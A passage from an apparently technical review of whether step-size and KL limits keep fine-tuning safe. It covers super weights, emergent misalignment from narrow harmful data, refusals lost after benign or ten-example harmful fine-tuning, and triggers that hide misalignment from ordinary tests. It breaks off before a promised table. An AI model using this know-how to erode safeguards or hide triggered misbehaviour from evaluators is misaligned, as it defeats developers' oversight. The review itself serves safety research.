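Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen, Wei and colleagues took the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original and rescaled it to the same lengths as the random steps. The direction of an official update to Qwen2.5-7B was about as harmless as a random one, but the direction from one pass through Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, did damage sooner. Moving in the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful examples quickly destroyed refusals but left the scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding intact.

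A model's outputs can change while its scores stay the same. These tests count each answer as right or wrong, and models inside the basin often reworded their answers while still getting them right. When the researchers scored the probabilities of answers instead, the results formed a smooth curve rather than a flat basin. A model in the basin could therefore still have become more likely to give a rare harmful answer.

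### Policy churn

Ordinary training steps can also change behaviour much more than experts expect. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto et al., 2022) studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action and taking the highest-valued one. In a typical run, a single gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10% of game states sampled from the agent's past play. The average over 15 games was about 9% for DoubleDQN, which learned from 32 recorded moves at a time, and 6% for R2D2, which had a different architecture and optimizer and used much larger batches.

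They also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original method, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000.

The Atari agents' preferred actions can change easily because the agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in outputs can completely change their behaviour. If two actions have estimated values of 5.01 and 5.00, a shift of 0.02 in one of them can reverse the choice. The total variation distance between the old and new policies in that state is then 1, the maximum. If the agent converted the values into probabilities and sampled from them, the KL divergence between the two policies would be at most 0.04. A language model set to always output its most probable token has the same weakness.

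Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of churn one at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the training data or gave the network fixed learning targets, and most changes were not between equivalent actions. Churn fell when they used a learning method that widens the gap between the best action and the next best, and fell most when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. They concluded that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. In a preliminary test, a classifier of handwritten digits showed no large churn. The average image changed label about ten times over training, while the preferred action in an average Atari state changed about a million times.

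Much of the churn made no difference to performance. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving. In many states the choice of action doesn't matter, for example when a character is already falling. Churn also helped the agents explore. Many agents still learned well without deliberate random moves, but performance collapsed in most games when the researchers also removed the churn from the agents' behaviour.

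Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn more generally as the average change in a network's outputs on inputs outside the training batch. To first order, training on one input changes the output for another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, so it can affect any output that depends on the same weights. Churn adds to the weaknesses of PPO's clipping because, even if every ratio in the current batch is within the permitted range, the update can push ratios out of range in other states, including states from earlier batches.

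Their remedy penalizes changes in the outputs on a second batch of inputs. It reduced churn and improved results in most of their tests. With networks four times as wide as usual, it raised PPO's average return on a simulated walking robot, Ant, from about 3,000 to 4,900. This is consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration, because Schaul and colleagues found that agents needed much less churn than they had. The penalty discourages output changes but doesn't rule them out, and it protects only inputs like those the agent has already encountered.

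Hussing and colleagues apply a related idea to differences between separate training runs. Their method makes the policy more random wherever two value estimates disagree. Across 18 control tasks, it reduced the divergence between finished policies by up to two orders of magnitude while maintaining performance, though training needed somewhat more data. The method does not limit how much a single update changes a policy.

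### Single weights that can break a model

In some language models, one weight matters more than thousands of others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the largest other weights, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

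These "super weights" lie mostly in early layers, in the same kind of matrix that model editing changes. The weight in Llama-7B multiplies an already large value and produces an enormous activation, which later layers pass on unchanged whatever the prompt. Removing the weight makes the model put too much probability on common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, but after the weight was removed the most likely word was "the", at 9%. Restoring only the enormous activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the output in other ways.

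Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues published. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. The largest weights in that model have a magnitude of about 0.83, so removing two weights is a step of length 1.2 at most. For comparison, the Adam step in the earlier example with a billion weights had a length of 0.32.

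In five other models, removing the two largest weights had no effect. But Subramanian and colleagues chose those weights by size, while Yu and colleagues looked for weights that produce enormous activations. Llama-3-8B collapsed and the similar Llama-3.1-8B did not, which suggests that the selection method explains at least part of the difference. These five models may have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues did not remove.

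Newer architectures may be less fragile. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) used activations to search several of these models for super weights. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel removed the candidate weights. The post suggests that the other models spread work more evenly between experts, but this is still a hypothesis, and the test was small.

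Removing a weight is an artificial change, so Subramanian and colleagues also trained selected weights and froze the rest. The table lists OLMo-1B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25%. LoRA is a common method that changes whole matrices through a small number of trainable values.

| What they trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7 |
| 100 highest-ranked weights | 25.3 |
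| 4,096 highest-ranked weights | 26.3 |
| 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix | 64.2 |
| The same kind of matrix, with LoRA | 68.8 |

The selected weights changed by about 8% on average. If that also held for the run with 100 weights, whose typical size would be about 0.2, the model lost all its ability at the task after moving a total distance of only about 0.2. So ordinary gradient training can do severe damage within a short distance, at least when it can move only sensitive weights. The evidence is limited, though, because the random comparison is a single run and the weights were apparently ranked by size. Yu and colleagues had found only two super weights in OLMo-1B, so most of the 4,096 must have been ordinary large weights.

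Large changes in the weights can also have little effect on the outputs. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting OLMo-1B's super weight and training a small patch to one row of a matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without recreating the original weight.

### Ordinary updates and limits on outputs

Defenders of step-size limits can reply that training rarely resembles a search for the most damaging direction. Developers fine-tune models constantly, and most of those models still write coherent text. The official Qwen update supports this view. But a gradient points in the direction that changes the outputs on the training data fastest, so how harmless a step is depends on what the model learns from those data.

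Typical gentleness is also difficult to turn into a guarantee. Chen, Wei and colleagues come closest, with a proof that covers every direction. Suppose a developer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight before using the model. If the noisy model has an average score of p on a test scored from 0 to 1, then after any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a distance D, the average score is at least

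Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives a true Lipschitz bound with respect to the weights, because the noise averages out sharp changes in the score.

For Qwen2.5-7B, they found that σ could be 0.003 while the refusal score stayed at or above 0.9. If D is also 0.003, the score is guaranteed to stay above 0.61. But one Adam step that moves each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 has a length of about 0.84, which is 280 times σ, and at that distance the guaranteed score is practically zero. The added noise has a length of about 250, so the model tolerates a random step that long, but the proof becomes uninformative for a chosen step less than a ten-thousandth of that length. Training a model to tolerate more noise would extend the guarantee. When the researchers did this with a 127-million-parameter model, it also forgot less during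 later fine-tuning.

Limits on the change in outputs avoid much of this problem. TRPO checks the actual KL divergence of each step, so it needs no Lipschitz constant and allows longer steps in flat directions. This check would also catch damage to a super weight, which affects the output for almost any prompt. It can still miss damage confined to inputs that nobody measures, such as the loss of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B that left its mathematics score intact.

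## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour elsewhere

Training measures changes in a model's outputs only on certain prompts, so a limit on those changes protects behaviour on other prompts only if a small change on the measured prompts means a small change on the others. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave harmfully across many subjects. This is a good test of that condition because the change on other subjects is large and easy to recognize.

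### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and other researchers discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight open questions were misaligned. The rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not show the effect.

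In most of these experiments, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count.

The update can be very small. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that later researchers produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters by training rank-1 LoRA adapters in a few layers. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it has 10,000 trainable values instead of 25 million. Limiting the number of trainable values therefore does not by itself prevent the effect.

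The effect is not universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. Reckless medical advice made all 12 misaligned on the same benchmark, though some of the benchmark's questions concern human safety and so overlap with the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to superficial features of the data. Training a misaligned model on a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct it almost at once, but this was largely because those examples differed in length from the harmful ones. When the lengths were equal, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

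### Why training finds the general solution

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training produces broader misalignment instead. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, about 60% of its answers to medical questions contained bad advice, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

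The first attempt to limit the misalignment to medical advice was to add good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. At a twelfth, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had barely learned the task.

A KL penalty worked much better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a closely parallel example in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimized the usual loss on the bad medical advice plus a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models. The penalty applied only to the non-medical examples, so the medical answers could still change. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

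So the model can learn a narrow solution. To find out why it doesn't do so in ordinary training, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a single vector added to the model's activations. Each acted on one layer of a 48-layer model.

1. They scaled each solution up and down and measured the training loss at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and typically did so with a smaller norm.

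2. They added noise at right angles to each solution. At every noise level, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution.

3. They trained a model to the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The model went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

One possible explanation is that a narrow solution has to recognize medical questions, and even rare failures to do so add a lot to the training loss. Suppose the general solution gives every bad answer in the data a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. The narrow solution gives a probability of 0.6 for the 95% of questions it recognizes as medical, and 0.001 for the rest. It fits 95% of the examples better, yet its average loss is higher, at 0.83. An obvious weakness of this hypothesis is that language models rarely fail to recognize medical questions.

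### Limits on the weights and the broader change

The general solution has the smaller weight norm, but its KL divergence from the original model is about twice that of the narrow one, on both medical and general questions. A limit on the weights and a limit on the outputs can therefore favour opposite solutions. For example, if the general solution has a norm of 1 and a divergence of 2 nats, and the narrow one has a norm of 1.5 and a divergence of 1 nat, then a norm limit of 1.2 permits only the general solution, while a divergence limit of 1.5 nats permits only the narrow one. A developer who chose the norm limit to avoid side effects would exclude the solution that has fewer of them.

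Restricting an update's rank can have a similar effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1 |
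| Rank 64 | 1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 |

Full fine-tuning did much less harm elsewhere than the rank-1 adapter, even though it moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, and instead strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already represents. But the pattern depends on the model and the data. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers.

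They also tested a weight limit directly by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights during full fine-tuning on insecure code. If such a penalty by itself pushed training towards the general solution, misalignment should have risen as the penalty grew. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, while the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. At the strongest setting, the model had apparently stopped learning the task at all. The experiment used one run per setting and a dataset on which full fine-tuning finds a narrow solution even without the penalty. The result counts against the idea that a weight penalty creates broad misalignment, but it leaves open whether a penalty would favour the general solution on medical advice, where training already tends towards that solution.

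Taking smaller steps has helped in some cases. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code with 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. In the open models, misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop before it appeared and still keep at least 90% of the model's progress on the task. They could never do this with models trained on medical advice, because misalignment appeared on average after 39% of that progress.

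Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, hoping to find a narrower solution, but no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss. Small steps seem to help when a model learns the narrow task before the general tendency, but when it learns both together, they mostly delay both the task learning and the misalignment.

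### A KL penalty on the fine-tuning data

Soligo and colleagues could write their non-medical examples because they knew which subject to leave out. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not know what a dataset is meant to teach. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested protections that such a company could apply to any dataset. Their KL penalty compares the original and fine-tuned models on the customer's training data.

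They trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples about code, law, medicine and security. They also tested whether each protection interfered with a harmless task, arithmetic with redefined symbols, which conflicts with what the model already knows. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8.

The table gives percentages, each from a single run. "General" is the share of misaligned answers to open questions, and "in-domain" is the share of harmful answers on the subject of the training data. The last column gives the range of accuracy over three sets of redefined symbols.

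| Protection | Law, general | Law, in-domain | Medicine, general | Medicine, in-domain | Redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30–38 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0–1 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.8 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 51.3 | 29–38 |
| Persona vector | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 29.7 | 32–39 |
| 5% random safe data | 2.3 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 52.0 | 29–38 |
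| 5% selected safe data | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 | 33–38 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 90% on both subjects, although training never measured the divergence on a general question. In the comparison of narrow and general solutions, the general solution diverged about twice as far even on medical questions, which suggests that a penalty on medical data also discourages it. A limit measured on some inputs therefore protected behaviour on others, but only because the broader change was also the larger one on the measured inputs, and nothing guarantees that in general.

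The penalty also made the narrow task harder to learn, because giving bad medical advice requires the model to diverge from the original on medical prompts, which the penalty discourages. Kaczér and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and found no value that both removed the general misalignment and preserved the narrow skill. At a weight of 0.03, 52.5% of medical answers and 10.3% of general ones were harmful. At 0.3, no general answers were harmful, but the medical figure fell to 6.6%. A company might welcome the loss of this skill, since few legitimate customers want a model that gives bad medical advice. But the penalty also kept the model from learning the redefined arithmetic, which is harmless, because it too requires answers that the original model considered very unlikely.

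The penalty does not block all new learning. On questions in Faroese, where the original model scored zero, the trained model did slightly better with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with a weight of 1.

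The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect. It sums the squared changes in the model's internal activations at every fifth layer, again on the training data. Varying the penalty weight over a hundredfold range barely changed general misalignment. It barely changed the in-domain results either, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrain training at any of these settings, and a much stronger one might have a different effect.

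### Persona vectors and safe examples

A persona vector limits the direction in which training changes a model, rather than the size of the change. To compute one, researchers run the model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be helpful, and take the average difference in its activations. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector already supplies the evil tendency that would help the model fit harmful data, so training builds less of that tendency into the weights.

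This gave the lowest general misalignment on medical data and left the arithmetic intact, but it also suppressed much of the in-domain behaviour. In reinforcement learning, at the strength that worked best in ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 66.3% before training to 38.3%. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and the vector pushes the model to misbehave while it generates them.

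The sign of the vector also matters. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction while they trained it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers to general questions rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs, while pushing in random directions did not increase them. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the push by building more of the misaligned tendency into the weights.

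It is also unclear whether one direction covers all kinds of harmful data. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed that the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 in one model, but found almost no similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. Blocking a direction found with one dataset may therefore give no protection against another, or may increase misalignment.

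Mixing in safe examples avoids some of these problems because it does not penalize changes on the training data. Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary, harmless conversations equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Randomly chosen examples helped a good deal, but adding more of them made the answers less coherent. On legal data, adding 20% increased the rate of incoherent answers to general questions from 23% to 33%. The researchers then selected examples that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do, leaving out refusals. When they added 20% of these instead, 13% of the answers were incoherent.

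They judged selected data the best method overall, but a larger model needed more of it. Qwen2.5-32B trained on medical advice still gave misaligned answers 7.9% of the time with 5% selected data, and the rate fell to 0.4% only when the share reached 50%.

Another group of researchers ranked the methods differently when they studied what they call selective generalization, in which a model learns a new skill without also acquiring unwanted behaviour. They compared seven methods while training Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation as alignment data. Adding these examples to the training data did not prevent general misalignment, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it weakened the narrow skill. A KL penalty on the same examples offered a better trade-off and also beat more elaborate methods such as gradient projection and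 a penalty on internal activations.

The two comparisons conflict less than their rankings suggest. Kaczér and colleagues measured KL divergence on the harmful data and did not try it on safe data. Both studies used similar amounts of safe data (5% of Kaczér and colleagues' 5,400 training examples is 270), so quantity probably doesn't explain why mixing worked better for them, but the quality of the examples might. In the other study, the model had not written the safe answers itself, and some were not especially well aligned. Training on such answers teaches the model to imitate them, whereas a KL penalty on the same prompts keeps it close to its earlier behaviour, which was better.

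### Which inputs to measure

The effect of a KL penalty depends heavily on the data used to compute it. If these are the fine-tuning data, the penalty opposes the intended change as well as the unintended one. Using other data allows the intended change, but protects only the behaviour that those data elicit.

In a small experiment, the selective-generalization researchers taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to choose a colour based on a point on a plane and a trigger word from one of seven categories. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions only. The model learned the change, but its accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. Adding training examples with one word from another category restored the right answers for that word but did little for other words. Examples with five words from one category helped more, and helped somewhat even in categories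 they did not cover.

They found a similar dependence with sycophancy. They trained the same kind of model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked the model to confirm it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too, most often in mathematics but also about capital cities and medicine. Only alignment examples about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on that subject. A developer who tried to prevent sycophancy with a few corrected facts about geography could therefore end up with a model that still agrees with a user's bad arithmetic.

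Li, Dai and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data. They measured this distance in the original model's activations, using 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This suggests measuring KL divergence on prompts that resemble the training data but fall outside its subject, as the parallel financial examples did.

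Distance is still too rough a guide to support a guarantee. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before computing the correlation, and this averaging hides much of the variation between individual prompts. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answers by tens of points on a 100-point scale, and distance did not predict which additions would have this effect.

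A model can also pass tests on ordinary prompts while keeping the harmful tendency. When Soligo and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the fine-tuned parameters were scaled up, which made them broadly misaligned. The models had learned the general direction, but the penalty had kept it too weak to affect their answers. With stronger penalties, scaling did not bring out any misalignment. A developer can use the same check on any adapter, since it needs no new training data.

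In other cases the harmful behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a cue that resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When a system prompt supplied such a cue by telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, 25% were misaligned. With 20% insecure code, the figure under that prompt was still 22%. Models further trained on 10,000 harmless conversations also looked aligned on the usual questions but not on prompts with such cues.

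In another test, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, so their experiments don't show whether a penalty on safe data leaves similar triggers behind. A limit on average divergence could easily miss them, because prompts with a trigger may be rare or absent among the prompts used to measure it.

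## How permitted steps add up

A model usually goes through many updates, so a limit that works for each one can still allow a large change overall. A chat model might learn to answer medical questions in one round of training, legal ones in the next and coding ones in a third, and each round can contain thousands of steps. Premise 3 assumes that limits on single steps also limit the whole course of training. Whether they do depends first on which model the change is measured from.

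### Limits measured from the previous model

Suppose a model writes instructions for making a poison in one response out of a million, and each round of training may raise that probability by at most 20%. If the rule compares each model with the one just before it, the probability can reach 1.2ⁿ in a million after n rounds. That is about 6 in a million after 10 rounds and 1.1% after 51, more than 10,000 times the original probability, although no round broke the rule. If the rule compares every model with the original, the probability can never exceed 1.2 in a million. TRPO and PPO limit how far each new policy can move from the previous one.

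How much change the steps can add up to also depends on the distance measure. Norms and total variation obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from start to finish is at most the sum of the steps. A developer who knows the number of rounds can therefore find the worst case by adding up the step limits.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a developer who adds up the divergences from each round can badly underestimate the last model's divergence from the original. Suppose that in the poison example nothing changes except the probability of the instructions. Averaged over the new model's responses, the divergence from the previous model never exceeds 0.0002 nats in any round, and all 51 divergences add up to about 0.001 nats. The last model's divergence from the original is 0.09 nats, nearly 90 times the sum.

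Gaussian distributions follow a weaker rule. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) gives an upper limit on the divergence from the first distribution to the third when the divergences from first to second and from second to third are both small. But a language model's next-word probabilities are not Gaussian, and no such limit exists for distributions in general.

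### Refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning

In a well-known example of unintended change over many steps, chat models stop refusing harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as harmful as possible. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, that share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama-2 run used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. With openly harmful data, ten examples and only five gradient steps raised Llama-2's share to 50%.

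The effect still appeared in 2026, when fine-tuning with LoRA in the *HyperSafe* experiments (2026) raised the average share of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the benchmark. The exact figures are uncertain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually run each experiment only once, and that different judge models can rate the same answer differently.

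Smaller steps seem to help. Qi, Zeng and colleagues saw more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches, and *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a lower learning rate as a simple precaution. But with the same number of steps, a lower learning rate also shortens the whole path, so these results don't show that small steps are safer when training covers the same distance.

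In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three rounds, on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples each. The model's safety score, which averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5 and finally 43.6. Each round lowered the score somewhat more than the one before. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. EWC, with its Fisher matrix recomputed for each subject, raised the final safety score only to 52.1.

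Their own method, SafeAnchor, kept the score at 85.2. It removes from each gradient most of the part that lies in directions important for safety, and it recalculates those directions after each subject. It also penalizes KL divergence from the previous model on safety prompts. After each subject, it compares the model's refusal rate with the original model's and adds safety training if the rate has fallen by more than 5%. If it compared the rate with the previous model's instead, the same tolerance would permit a fall of 14% after three rounds and 64% after 20. The extra training was needed in only 3 of 15 rounds, so most of the protection probably came from the other parts of the method.

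Safety does not always wear away like this. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models to use simulated tools safely and then to be more helpful. The models kept 84% of the safety gain, although the second stage limited their distance only from the models produced by the first stage. Safety here mostly meant taking care with legitimate requests, such as checking which files matter before deleting any. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap more in this setting than in chat, and does not see the result as contradicting the earlier findings.

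Plaut's experiment also shows why a developer might prefer to measure distance from the previous model. The original models scored poorly on safety, so limiting the distance from them would have pulled the trained models back towards unsafe behaviour.

### A path that bends into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why training on harmless data damages refusals, even though random steps in a large model mostly miss the few directions that refusals depend on. They argue that training can start at right angles to those directions and still curve into them if three conditions hold.

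1. Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. The Fisher matrix for refusals has a few large eigenvalues, and the others are close to zero. Moving the weights along the few sensitive directions damages refusals, while other movements do little.

2. Training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions. The initial gradient of the new task has almost no component along them.

3. The path bends towards them. As the weights move, the gradient changes, and this change does have a component along the sensitive directions.

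Let g be the initial gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + ½ t² H g.

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second has one that grows with t². The damage grows with the square of the distance moved in those directions, so it grows with t⁴.

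A model with two weights illustrates this. Let x be a harmless weight and y a sensitive one, both starting at zero. The new task's loss is −x − xy, and the damage to refusals is 4y². At the start, changing y does not affect the loss, so training raises only x. Once x is above zero, raising y also lowers the loss, and y grows to about t²/2 after training time t. The damage is then about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2.

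Springer and colleagues conclude that, early in training, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16. If damage grew as the fourth power throughout a run, a test a tenth of the way through would measure only a ten-thousandth of the final damage.

Making the steps smaller does not help, because the theorem already describes the limit of infinitely small steps. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps gives nearly the same final parameters. If the theory is right, premise 3 can fail even when every step is small and the first steps point away from the sensitive directions.

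Some limits would still work. Removing the sensitive component from every gradient would keep y at zero in the example, though in a real model the sensitive directions can rotate during training. Limiting the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the safety prompts, would restrict the damage directly, because in this theory the damage equals that divergence.

The theory rests on several assumptions:

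- The original model is already optimal for refusals. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that near the start the damage is at least what the Fisher formula gives, minus a third-order error.
- Training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. Developers actually use random batches and optimizers such as Adam.
- The loss and the Fisher matrix change smoothly, and the sensitive directions rotate slowly enough that the bending outweighs the rotation.
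- The new task really does bend the path towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but only if this condition holds, and they do not prove that it holds for ordinary tasks.

The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error that may be as large as a constant times t³, and for short times t³ is larger than t⁴ (100 times as large at t = 0.01). The proof therefore needs to assume that the error is much smaller along the actual path. This is true in the two-weight example, because the damage depends only on y. In a real model, the set of harmless weights could curve in the same direction as the path, and the damage would then be smaller than the theorem implies.

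The experiments test only part of this theory. Springer and colleagues compressed the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions, estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, and found a few dominant eigenvalues. This supports the first condition, although a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues anyway. They then fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions.

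With full fine-tuning, bad medical and financial advice overlapped about as much as openly harmful data did, while most of the harmless datasets overlapped less. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harm. Harm also varied widely between models. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the same training did not make the Llama model more harmful.

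Springer and colleagues did not measure how strongly the paths bent, which they considered too computationally demanding, and they did not track the damage over time. The fourth-power law is therefore untested. A developer could test it by measuring the loss of refusals at many points in a run. If the damage grew in proportion to t² from the start, the path probably had a sensitive component from the beginning, and bending would not be needed to explain the damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports such a component when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ten harmful examples, but that does not show what happens with harmless data.

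The theory would also be weaker if refusals and useful skills depended on the same directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which safety training had changed five models. Updates along these directions were unusually effective both at improving mathematics and at making a model harmful. Removing the directions from an update trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. If learning in general relies on the most sensitive directions, training on a new task would probably move a model along them from the first step. However, Ponkshe and colleagues derived their directions from weight changes rather than from a Fisher matrix for refusals, so these may not be the directions the theory describes.

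### Damage in the last layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes a harmful request, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B received extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until neither model gave an unsafe answer on a standard test. The models were then fine-tuned on Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests they answered unsafely after fine-tuning.

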